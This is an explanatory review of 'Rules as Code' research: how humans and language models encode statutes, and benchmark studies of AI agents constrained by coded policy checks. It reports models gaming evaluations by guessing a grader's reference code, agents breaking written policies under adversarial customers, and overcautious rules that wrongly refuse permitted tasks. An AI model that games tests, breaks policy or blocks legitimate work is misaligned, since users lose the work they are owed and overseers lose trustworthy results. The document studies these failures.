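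The programmers were third-year computer science students at the US Military Academy at West Point and had two weeks for the task, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). One group had to implement "the letter of the law", and some of its members found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would. Another group received a spoken briefing and a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

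Because every student had the same speeds and limits, the differences must come from the programs. But one unusual program at each extreme would be enough to produce that range. The students also had no legal training, so encoders with legal training might do better.

Limited evidence suggests that even people with relevant expertise encode the same law differently. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, cites a 2021 study by Witt and colleagues in which legally trained people encoded the Australian Copyright Act. Their encodings diverged unless they had first agreed on the key terms. Escher, in *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, reports preliminary results from a similar experiment, in which experts in law and in computing each built a tool to advise laypeople on whether a statute applied to them. The experts varied considerably in how they encoded the law and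 in how confident they were about the result.

Agreeing on terms first makes encodings more alike, but it doesn't make them more accurate. If the coders decide together that a "copy" includes the temporary file a browser stores, all their programs will treat that file as a copy, whether or not a court would. The copyright study had few participants and no standard measure of similarity, and the researchers thought that only courts could settle what the Act meant. The blogger gauntlet173, in *ICAIL 2021*, objects that people apply laws long before any court interprets them, and that an interpretation nobody disputes is authoritative enough. That is fair for provisions that officials and citizens have applied for years without dispute. Agreement among a few coders in an experiment is weaker evidence, because the people with a reason to disagree didn't take part.

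### Nine language models and ten provisions

A language model can encode a provision in minutes, which makes it practical to compare many encodings in detail. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) asked nine models from different companies to formalise ten provisions of EU law, including articles of the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation. Each encoding is a tree with a yes-or-no legal result at the top, such as "this practice is prohibited", and the conditions below it, joined by "and", "or" and their negations.

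Vernie and Grabmair explain their method with a fictitious rule. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. It must delete the data if "(a) the retention period has expired; (b) the person has requested erasure", and the rule deliberately omits the "and" or "or" between the two. Two encoders could therefore write:

```
A: keep if basis and not (expired or requested)
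B: keep if basis and not (expired and requested)
```

Without a legal basis, both programs refuse. With one, they compare as follows:

| Period expired | Erasure requested | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | keep | keep |
| yes | no | delete | keep |
| no | yes | delete | keep |
| yes | yes | delete | delete |

Real provisions have too many conditions for a table like this, so a solver searches for sets of facts on which A and B give different results, as it does when Cedar's analyser compares two policies. It drops every fact that isn't needed to guarantee different results and records the remaining pattern. It then searches again, excluding the patterns already recorded, until it finds no new ones. Here it would record two patterns. Both include a legal basis, but one has an expired period and no request, while the other has a request and an unexpired period. A language model then turns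 a pattern into a story that a lawyer can judge. In one story, a hospital holds a patient's records, the retention period ended last month, and the patient hasn't asked for anything. Program A requires the hospital to delete the records, while program B lets it keep them.

Two encoders rarely use the same words or the same level of detail, so another model call has to match the concepts in one tree with those in the other before the solver can start. If B divides "requested" into requests by letter and requests by email and A doesn't, the comparison treats "requested" as a single fact and ignores the detail beneath it. Two trees with hardly any matching concepts will appear equivalent because the solver has almost nothing to compare. Vernie and Grabmair therefore excluded the pairs with little overlap, which left 304 of the original 360.

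About half of those 304 pairs gave the same answer in every case the solver could consider. The others gave different answers on anywhere from one pattern of facts to tens of thousands. Greater overlap between two trees barely helped to predict how much they would disagree, so a reviewer can learn little about whether two encodings decide cases alike from how similar they look. Gemini 3.1 Pro's encodings gave different answers from the others in 71% of its pairs, and Qwen 3.5's did in 32%. These figures don't rank the models by quality, since a model that was the only one to read a provision correctly would disagree with all the others.

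One disagreement concerns the AI Act's ban on systems that use biometric data, such as facial measurements, to infer a person's race. The ban has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Suppose a company sells police forces a system that infers race from faces but doesn't label or filter such datasets. The encodings by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 treat law enforcement as a separate exception, so they permit the system. Those by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 also require the data to have been lawfully acquired, and they prohibit the system. Human readers disagree about the exception too. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, and civil-society groups argue for a narrower reading.

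Another disagreement comes from a plain mistake in Kimi K2.5's encoding. Under the EU directive on unfair contract terms, a term can be unfair only if the parties didn't negotiate it individually, and a business that claims they did must prove it. In the test case, a gym manager improvises a clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries, and the gym can't prove that the customer negotiated it. The encoding treats a clause as unfair only if the gym drafted it in advance and also can't prove negotiation. The manager improvised this one, so the program doesn't classify it as unfair. Vernie and Grabmair call this an error, because the burden of proof is meant to protect the customer, not to add a condition the customer has to meet.

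They also found a mistake that the comparison could not have revealed, because two encodings shared it and the solver detects only disagreements. Kimi's encoding and GLM-5.1's both define "not individually negotiated" as drafted in advance, although the directive presents advance drafting as only one case of it. The comparison could also overstate the number of real disputes, because the models saw only the article itself, without the definitions elsewhere in the same law or the official guidance. A lawyer who had those might dismiss some of the disputes.

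### Code that runs and code that is right

Studies of machine-written rules often report how much of the code is syntactically valid, because a computer can check that automatically. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) argue that models can already translate statutes into code, citing a study in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was valid. Syntactic validity is the weakest available test. Both data-retention programs above would pass it, even though at least one of them is wrong.

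Permissions are better suited to measuring correctness, because researchers can write the requirements themselves and know what they meant. Vatsa and colleagues compiled 200 Cedar policies from structured specifications and had a language model restate each specification in ordinary English. When GPT-6-Luna translated the English directly into Cedar, it produced a policy every time, but only 132 of the 200 permitted exactly the same requests as the original. When the same model used AutoCedar, the system built by Vatsa and colleagues, 178 policies matched.

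AutoCedar splits the work so that a reviewer, either a person or another model, never has to judge a whole policy at once. In one example, a musician shares an unreleased album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download an embargoed track. The reviewer first approves the vocabulary, then a short formula for each sentence. From these the software calculates "floors", sets of requests that the final policy must allow, and "ceilings", which limit what it may allow. A model writes the policy, and a solver checks it against both. When the researchers deliberately deleted the embargo rule, the solver produced a request by the producer to download an embargoed track, which broke the ceiling. The model would then receive that request and a message that its policy was too permissive.

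The solver can't catch a mistake in what the reviewer has approved. If the vocabulary records only that somebody is a "band member", a member of any band could download this musician's album. The floors and ceilings would contain the same error, so the policy would pass every check. AutoCedar passed all 221 tasks in a benchmark that supplied the floors and ceilings in advance, which is good evidence that the model can satisfy a given target. The 178 matches are more informative because AutoCedar had to work out the target from the English.

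A third test used requirements that other people had written for a hospital system, a university course catalogue and a conference. The researchers wrote 316 requests with known answers. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of them, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and got 109 right. Most of its errors were in the hospital system, where its categories were too broad to capture the distinctions the permissions depended on.

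These results are encouraging for companies that write their own permissions, but they don't carry over easily to statutes. The 200 English requirements began as formal specifications, so each had one correct translation, which the AI Act's exception for law enforcement may not have.

### Chains of exceptions

Some developers might prefer to skip the encoding and let a language model read the rule afresh for each case. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this with rules whose exceptions have exceptions. One set comes from an invented law on spacecraft crews. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt in every case. As a formula, the requirement comes out like this:

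```
satisfied if (hours >= 500 and licence)
          or (age >= 60 and not orbital)
          or hours >= 1000
```

Consider a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence. The first two lines fail and the third succeeds, so this applicant qualifies. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the applicant in all three runs, apparently because they treated the exemption for veterans as though it also depended on age. These are the scores on all 68 spacecraft cases:

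| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | not retested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 | not retested |

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When the researchers told a model to consider each exemption independently, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but 20 wrongful approvals appeared.

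Simpson and colleagues focus on how the results changed between March and April. The prompt, the cases and the names of the models stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.6 corrected six of its seven errors and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got two more cases wrong. On an insurance policy with a longer chain, GPT-5.4 scored 56 out of 58 in March and got a perfect score on a larger set in April. The researchers then wrote 20 harder insurance cases. GPT-5.4 got all of them right with low reasoning and 19 right at its default setting, which used no extended reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 got 18 right. A company that had tested one of these models in March could not have relied on the result in April, even if the model had improved.

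The test is less informative about whether encoding is better. Simpson and colleagues work with Aethis, a company that sells a rule engine, and they report that the engine got every case right. The correct answers came from the engine's own encoded rules, so a perfect score was guaranteed. The engine's answers have the advantage of not changing until somebody edits the rules, but if an encoder had got the veterans' exemption wrong, the engine would reject the 59-year-old every time. The engine also did better than three leading models on nine outside legal tasks, which is stronger evidence because other people had written the answers.

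The researchers also withdrew an earlier finding that GPT-5.4 failed four of 11 insurance cases at low reasoning effort. When they repeated the test, the model got all 11 right. All these models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier. Among the strongest, failures on the original cases had mostly disappeared within weeks.

### An election with more than one result

Official records can supply answers that the people encoding a law didn't write. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026) applied Italy's electoral law to the votes of the 2022 general election. The law first determines how many proportional seats each party or coalition wins nationally, then distributes those seats among 27 constituencies. In each constituency, parties receive whole seats first, and any left over go to the parties with the largest fractions, except those that have already reached their national total.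 The law doesn't specify the order in which to carry out these steps across the country.

A small invented election shows why the order matters. Each constituency has one leftover seat, and each party is entitled to one more seat nationally.

| Constituency | Party X's fraction | Party Y's fraction |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| South | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If officials start with North, X wins the seat there and reaches its total, so it can't win South as well and that seat goes to Y. If they start with South, X wins there and Y takes North. Each party gets one seat either way, but different people enter parliament.

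Silvia Crafa had earlier identified three procedures that fit the wording. One of them completes the constituencies one after another, as in the example. When Coppola ran it on the real votes with the constituencies in reverse order, six deputies lost their seats to six others. A thousand random orders produced 560 different outcomes. In 29% of them, no rule in the text could assign the last one or two seats, and in another 9% the parties' totals changed. The procedure that officials use doesn't depend on the order, except that the law settles ties by lot. It elects four deputies who would not win seats under the one-after-another procedure run in the order of the officials' worksheets.

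Coppola could check the encoding against the official result, name by name. The encoding matched 389 of the 391 seats it covered, and the two exceptions are among four seats that a parliamentary committee is investigating. The comparison was strict enough to reveal when the program misread a single sentence of the law, so this encoding is better supported than the others described so far.

The match confirms that Coppola reproduced the officials' procedure. It doesn't confirm that the procedure was the right one, because the officials would have produced the same list of winners whether or not it was. Coppola calls all three procedures "algorithmically admissible", meaning that they carry out the operations in the text, but doesn't claim that all three would survive in court. A judge might reject one for reasons outside the text. The 560 outcomes measure how much the wording leaves open,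 not how likely Italy was to end up with a different parliament, since nobody proposes to shuffle the country's constituencies.

### Grading a rule against what companies reported

Bae had far more decisions to work with. Under Korean law, small and medium-sized companies receive tax and other benefits, and listed companies state in their annual reports whether they qualify. Bae wrote a program to decide whether a company qualifies from its revenue, assets and industry, and compared the results with 10,901 of these statements from the financial years 2015 to 2023. The program's results matched the statements in 89.1% of cases.

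Some of the most important legal provisions are easy to overlook. The government changed the size limits in 2015, and a transitional provision at the end of the amendment let companies that had qualified under the old limits keep their status until 31 March 2018. Including this provision and a related rule raised the program's agreement with the statements for the first three years from 83–86% to 89–90%.

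The meaning of the transitional provision is also disputed. Companies that outgrow the limits ordinarily get a three-year grace period, but companies protected by the provision "shall not be deemed SMEs" under that rule. Suppose a company has been too large since 2015 and relied on the provision. On one reading, it can't use the grace period while the provision protects it, but its three years begin in April 2018. On the other, it never gets the grace period and loses its SME status in April 2018. No court or ministry appears to have settled the question.

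The two readings give different answers for 189 company statements. In 130 of them, the company reported the status it would have under the stricter reading, which was Bae's own. This is useful evidence because a company that reports losing its status gives up benefits, so it has little reason to do so carelessly. Many of the other 59 statements repeat the previous year's sentence word for word. But the companies are assessing themselves, and they could all misread the law in the same way. The count is also sensitive to small errors. About 2% of the answers Bae's software first extracted from the reports were wrong, and before Bae corrected them, the two readings matched the companies' statements almost equally often.

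The records were also not quite independent of the program, because Bae chose when the ordinary grace period begins by which option better fitted the companies' statements. To test that choice, Bae made it again using only half of the companies and checked it on the other half, where it also fitted better. This test guards against a coincidence among particular companies, but not against a mistake that most companies make.

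Bae then had four language models write the program from different selections of the law, and graded each attempt twice, once against Bae's own program and once against the companies' statements. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the results were:

| Law supplied to the model | Agreement with Bae's program | Agreement with companies |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller set, with related provisions | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| Fixed list of three main provisions | 96.8% | 88.4% |
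| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |

The fuller set of provisions improved the result over the fixed list by about two percentage points when measured against Bae's program, but by about half a point when measured against the companies' judgments. Some shrinkage is inevitable, because a faithful copy of Bae's program also copies its mistakes. Bae's analysis suggests that copied mistakes don't fully explain where the gains fell, but the planned comparison found no selection of provisions that worked better across all four models. In such studies, a score of 99% may mean that a model has learned to read the law like the person who wrote the answers.

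One of the generated programs also reached the right answers by applying the wrong rule. It had no access to the transitional provision, so it gave the affected companies the ordinary grace period. The two rules produce the same results until 2018, so a test that stopped there would have missed the error.

Models can also pick up the expected answers from their surroundings. Bae ran a first round of tests inside the project's own folder, then discarded it after the names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, a model that had been given no law named the correct revenue limit every time. Once isolated from the files, it did so 60% of the time. In a related test on German hospital rules, a model speculated in its notes about "the benchmark author's reference code" and included a guess at it. A model that tries to guess the grader's program is no longer working only from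 the law, and more careful wording of the statute would not prevent this kind of gaming.

### What drafters can do with a disagreement

Supporters of Rules as Code find disagreements like these useful because a drafter can fix some of them easily. A single "or" would settle the data-retention rule. A traffic law could define when one speeding offence ends and another begins. The gap in the Italian law is especially hard to find by reading because, as Coppola points out, each clause is clear on its own and the problem appears only when someone carries them all out. Vernie and Grabmair suggest using their solver to compare a statute before and after an amendment, which could reveal unintended consequences.

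This only works if the list of disagreements is short enough to read. One pair of encodings in the study differed on 58,283 patterns of facts. The researchers grouped patterns with the same cause and limited the number per provision, which reduced the output for all ten provisions to 148 scenarios. A lawyer could get through those in a few days, but would still have to separate real ambiguities from mistakes like Kimi's. The researchers also haven't checked whether each story accurately represents its pattern.

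Exposing an ambiguity in a law helps less once the law is in force. The Korean provision expired in 2018, and Bae's program still had to assume one reading of it. A practising lawyer who reviewed the program preferred that reading but recommended presenting both. A bank that used such a program to price loans could also present both readings for the 78 affected companies, and tell them that their status was disputed instead of giving a definite answer that no court had confirmed.

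## Benchmark tests of AI agents held to coded rules

Even correctly encoded rules that stop a bank's AI agent from making forbidden payments may also block payments that customers are entitled to make. Researchers measure both effects by giving agents simulated jobs, such as managing an airline's bookings, with and without the rules. Coded rules reliably stop the violations they describe, and in most of these tests agents also completed more of their tasks with the rules than without them. Results can be much worse when nobody has checked the rules for wrongful refusals.

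### A check before every tool call

An agent acts by proposing tool calls, which are structured requests such as "cancel reservation RES123". In the usual design, an enforcement point checks each call against the coded rules, much as Racioppi's proxy does. If the enforcement point refuses a call, the agent gets an error message, usually with the reason, and can try something else.

Many of the tests use τ-bench or its successor, τ²-bench. The agent works in customer service for an airline or an online shop, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The airline's policy, for example, forbids cancelling a flight that the customer has already taken, but the benchmark's cancellation tool doesn't check whether the flight has been taken. Reddy, Challaram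 and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested the small model GPT-4o-mini on the 50 airline tasks. In 78% of its failures, the database was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

A useful test must measure both the violations the rules prevent and the legitimate tasks the agent still completes, because a check that refused every call would prevent every violation. Some researchers combine the two by counting a task as a success only if the agent finished it without breaking a rule. That is a sensible standard for a business, but it can hide a fall in the number of tasks finished.

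### How much of a policy can be coded

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that most gave the agent no specific policy that could be coded. In 61% of them, the agent received no safety rules at all, and in another 24% it received only goals such as refusing anything "unsafe".

The researchers then examined three policies in detail. Two came with their benchmarks, the airline tasks and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car. The third was for MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant that handles electronic medical records and had no policy of its own. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 rules for it. An automated hazard analysis produced 5,138 more candidates, which the researchers sampled and condensed to 38, making 88 in all. After setting aside sentences that only gave information or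 that the agent could not act on, they judged which of the remaining rules ordinary program code could enforce:

| Policy | Rules in scope | Rules that code could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 |
| Car assistant | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 |

That is 93 of 126 rules, or 74%. Most need only a simple check, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it. Five require tracking the order of actions or the flow of information. The percentage depends heavily on which policies are chosen, and the policy with the lowest share is also the one that no practitioner wrote.

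Hong and colleagues coded the rules for all three benchmarks and ran the agents with and without that code. The prompt included the full policy both times, so the test measures what the code adds to written instructions.

| Tasks | Model | Runs with a violation, no coded rules | Tasks completed, no coded rules | Tasks completed, coded rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
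| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Violations fell to zero when the coded rules were enforced. This result was almost inevitable, because the same checks that blocked violations in one version of the test counted them in the other. CAR-bench's own policy score rose from 0.83 to 0.97. This is more independent evidence, though the score relies partly on a language model as judge.

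The effect on task completion is less certain. The airline gains could be due to chance, since there were only 50 tasks. Compared with an agent that sends raw web requests instead of using prepared tools, the medical gain shrinks to three points, which could also be due to chance. But completion did not fall in any of the tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with a reason stops the agent from finishing with the wrong result and guides it towards an acceptable one.

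### The medical policy in Cedar

Code could enforce 34 of the medical assistant's 88 rules, and the researchers coded 23 of those by hand. Of the other 11, the benchmark already enforced one, and ten required medical knowledge that the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) tried to cover more of the policy automatically. Gemini 3 Pro translated the 88 rules into Cedar. Cedar's tools checked the result for errors and contradictions, and another model judged whether it matched the text. Claude Opus 4.7 added constraints that it found in Hong and colleagues' software but not in the written policy. The team then replayed recorded runs of the medical assistant and counted those in which the Cedar rules would have blocked at least one call.

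| Recorded runs | Blocked, all runs | Blocked, runs containing a write |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, raw web requests | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary tasks, prepared tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary tasks, tools with the 23 hand-coded rules | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial tasks, raw web requests | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial tasks, prepared tools | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
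| Adversarial tasks, tools with the 23 hand-coded rules | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

A write is any call that changes a record, such as ordering a drug. In the adversarial tasks, the simulated user tries to make the agent break a rule, so a high block rate is desirable. But the Cedar rules also blocked nearly every ordinary run that contained a write. Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rates to the rules' wider coverage of the policy. Overly strict rules would produce the same rates, and the team did not measure whether agents could still do their work.

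There is some reason to suspect over-blocking. The two rules that fired most often did so 416 times each. One requires the agent to restate the patient's identity before a write, and the other requires confirmation. Cedar relies on the surrounding software to report a confirmation, and if that report is missing, the confirmation rule blocks even confirmed writes. Mondl and colleagues also write that runs without a write cannot be blocked, yet their totals imply that the Cedar rules blocked 82 such runs in the third row of the table.

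Hong and colleagues' agent completed about 200 of the 300 ordinary tasks with its 23 rules in place. If Mondl and colleagues replayed those runs, the Cedar rules blocked more than 60 successful ones, because they let only 133 runs through. Some of those refusals may have been right, since the benchmark doesn't score compliance with the policy, and an agent can pass by updating the correct record without first asking for confirmation. A live agent might also have asked for confirmation after a refusal and tried again, which isn't possible in a replay. Measuring how much useful work these rules prevent would require a live test that scored both task completion and compliance with the policy.

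### Counting wrongful refusals

Reddy and colleagues show how to audit a rule once it is running. They coded four airline rules, which raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repetition gave almost the same gain. They then compared each refusal with the benchmark's correct solution to the task. If the correct solution includes the refused action, the refusal was wrong. The audit covered the four rules and a fifth candidate:

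| Rule | Refusals | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible reservations | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Respect the baggage allowance | 42 | 40 |
| Restrictions on basic economy tickets | 18 | 3 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

The baggage rule was wrong 95% of the time, but the overall success rate did not reveal this because it had still risen. The cancellation rule produced nearly all the gain. Removing any one of the other four rules, even the passenger rule, which had made no mistakes, slightly raised the success rate. A correct refusal can still leave an agent stuck. In one task, the agent repeatedly received the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

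Coded rules also add little when the tools already contain the checks. In τ²-bench's online shop, for example, the cancellation tool rejects forbidden cancellations. The success rate there fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with coded rules added. The drop could be due to chance, although Reddy and colleagues traced much of it to a bug that refused corrected requests.

Testing a rule on recordings of an agent's past runs can reveal wrongful refusals before the rule takes effect, as long as the recordings include successful runs. In *MetaAct*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules from an agent's past failures. When the model was given only failed runs from a simulated online shop, its first rule would have interfered with 61.4% of the successful runs. The researchers therefore gave it successful runs too, and rejected any rule that blocked too many useful actions in the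 recordings.

### AgentSpec's triggers, checks and responses

Many rules need a response other than a refusal. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. This one covers bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger
    Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent makes a transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not, it asks the user to approve the transfer. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a prepared action, or have the language model reconsider. The rule is easy to read because the difficult check is in a separate function, "is_to_family_member", which a programmer has to write. If that function compares only first names, it will treat a transfer to a new colleague called Bob as a transfer to the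 user's son Bob.

Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. Hand-written rules stopped a simulated household robot from completing any hazardous tasks in the ten categories tested, but its completion rate for safe tasks also fell, from 58.62% to 54.26%. With the rules in place, a self-driving car obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios that had previously led to traffic violations. For an agent that writes and runs code, the rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers let 58 of them through after judging them harmless. In practice, a user would have to make those decisions. The code test included no ordinary programming jobs, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

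Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did less well than the hand-written ones. They caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring, the model wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. The hand-written rule stops the robot only if the target isn't on a list of things that may get wet.

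Later researchers have used AgentSpec for comparison and obtained very different results. When Zhao and colleagues tested it with rules written by a language model, the agent completed 34% of household tasks, compared with 85% for an agent without the rules. It completed none of 100 shopping tasks, while the agent without the rules completed 12. In other tests, researchers who encoded the policy themselves found that AgentSpec often helped. All the tests used the same rule language, so the quality of the rules probably explains much of the difference.

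### Agent-C and the order of actions

Some rules concern what the agent has done before. A shop's agent should identify a customer before it opens an order, for example. Agent-C, a system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has a language for such rules. In simplified form, this one reads:

```
before(
    get_order_details(order_id = X),
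    find_user_id_by_email(email = any) returned U,
    owner_of(X) == U
)
```

Before the agent opens order X, it must have looked up by email the customer who owns the order. The software keeps a list of the agent's calls and their results. For each new call, a solver checks whether the list could still satisfy every rule with that call added.

Agent-C checks each call while the model is producing it. A language model writes a few characters at a time, choosing each piece from a list of likely continuations. If the call fails the check, Agent-C can return an open model to the point where it began to name the tool and have it choose again. Commercial providers don't give access to the full list of continuations, so with their models Agent-C discards the whole call and sends the prompt again. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completed 42% of shop tasks when Agent-C went back and 37% when it started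 again, and going back required less text.

Kamath and colleagues ran 115 tasks in τ-bench's online shop. They counted a task as completed only if the agent also obeyed the policy.

| Model | Control | Runs that obeyed the policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | policy in the prompt only | 38% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard, a model that judges each call | 77% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84% | 37% |
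| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | policy in the prompt only | 92% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | policy in the prompt only | 93% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80% |

The judge model made the agent more compliant but much less useful, the trade-off that critics of guardrails expect. Agent-C avoided this on the shop tasks. On the 50 airline tasks, it also reached full compliance, but with Qwen3-32B it completed 36% of them, compared with 39% for AgentSpec. Across the ordinary tasks in both settings, Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per task with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it.

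### Soteria and plans checked in advance

Refusing a bad call may come too late if earlier actions have already made the task impossible. Soteria, which He, Desai and colleagues (2026) present in *SOTERIA*, has the agent write a plan first and checks the plan before any tool runs. The plan is a kind of flowchart. Each step calls a tool, and the result determines which branch comes next. One of the airline rules, translated from logical notation, is:

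```
for every call C to cancel a reservation
    there is an earlier call D to check for flown flights
    with D.reservation == C.reservation
    and D.result == "none flown"
```

Suppose the agent plans to look up a reservation, calculate how long ago the customer made it, and cancel it if that was within the last 24 hours. The software follows every branch and finds one that reaches the cancellation without checking whether any flights have already been flown. It returns the plan with an explanation, and the agent can try again up to eight times. A monitor also checks each call during the run, because the agent may depart from its plan or fail to produce one that passes.

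Checking a plan also helps enforce rules about what must happen later. Schneider showed that a monitor can't enforce such rules merely by stopping a program. In one set of Soteria's tests, the agent must read each file back after writing it. The software can reject a plan that omits this step, and it checks again for unmet duties at the end of the task.

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks from the airline, the online shop and Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office jobs such as editing documents. These are the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6:

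| Tasks | Completed, policy in the prompt only | Of these, without a violation | Completed with Soteria, no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Online shop (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On the office jobs, Soteria raised the number of tasks completed without a violation but lowered the total number completed. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a violation does. Failing to read back a file might do harm if it is a payroll file, but not if it is a shopping list.

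The coded rules account for only part of the gain on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, the share completed without a violation rose from 34% to 44% when the agent just wrote an unchecked plan. Checking the plan and building it from prepared parts raised the share to 50%, and adding the monitor raised it to 60%. Only the monitor eliminated violations. Soteria is expensive in conversations because the agent makes a new plan after each customer message. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about 80 cents instead of 32.

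The team spent a few hours per benchmark on the rules, which a language model first drafted. While auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected some rules and added missing ones. This is good practice for a company, but it inflates a benchmark score because the rules were revised using results from the same test. A fairer test would finalize the rules first and then run them on new tasks.

### Coded rules against written instructions

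In most of these tests, the agents without coded rules had the policy in their prompts and still broke it. The most direct comparison comes from Zhao and colleagues, who gave an agent the same rule in two forms. In ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulation, an agent that selects the object it is testing before selecting the thermometer can end the experiment at once. The researchers either described the correct order in the prompt or removed the wrong action from the agent's options. They did the same with rules for a simulated shop. The table gives the share of runs with a violation:

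| Setting | No added rule | Rule in the prompt | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Online shop | 40% | 39% | 1% |

Reminding an agent of a rule when it breaks it works better than instructing it at the start. In a further ScienceWorld test with GPT-4.1-mini, Zhao and colleagues sent the agent a message when it broke the rule but didn't block the action. This raised its average score by 5.65 points, though some violations continued. Both blocking the action and sending the message raised the score by 8.63 points. Some of the benefit in other studies may therefore come from the error messages, as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge about their own study.

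Zhao and colleagues used fairly small models, and stronger ones follow instructions better. In Hong and colleagues' airline test, the share of runs with a violation fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5. None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026, which may break written policies even less often. The advantage of coded rules is clearer when someone is trying to get around the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the shop's written policy in 93% of ordinary tasks, but in only four of the 17 tasks where the simulated customer had a forbidden goal. The customer achieved that goal in five of the 17 tasks with the written policy and in none with Agent-C.

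### Missing rules, false facts and matters of judgement

The designers of a benchmark decide in advance what counts as a violation, so the test can't detect an agent breaking a rule that nobody wrote. Coded rules will miss the same violations outside a benchmark. When o1 wrote rules to protect important configuration files, it listed the files in its examples and overlooked similar ones. The ten medical rules that Hong and colleagues left uncoded are a more serious gap, because an assistant that passes all 23 checks could still order a drug in the wrong units.

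A checker can also apply a correct rule to false facts. In one airline task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Reddy and colleagues' rule blocked the cancellation in all 16 runs because it uses the airline's database, not the conversation. Other rules use less reliable information. Agent-C's rule about orders accepts anyone who supplies the right email address, so a thief who knows Ana's address would pass. In Hong and colleagues' ownership check, the agent itself supplies the customer's identity. An agent that copied the owner's name from the ticket would pass unless another rule tied that name to a login.

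Designers disagree about how far to trust the language model with these facts. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a checker that records facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that the user has approved a transfer has no effect. The checker in *ActGov* (2026) applies fixed rules but has a language model extract some of the facts, such as where a value in a request came from. This allows rules about things no database records, but if the model extracts a fact incorrectly, even an exact rule can give the wrong result.

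Some requirements are hard to code because they depend on judgement. Hong and colleagues found four kinds: rules about tone, bans on making things up, instructions to follow a conversational procedure, and rules that need common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. The researchers suggest a cruder rule that code can enforce, which blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A customer who wrote "I'd like something for the delay" would get nothing, while one who had read about the rule online could lift the block by typing the word.

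## A simulated market governed by a published rule file

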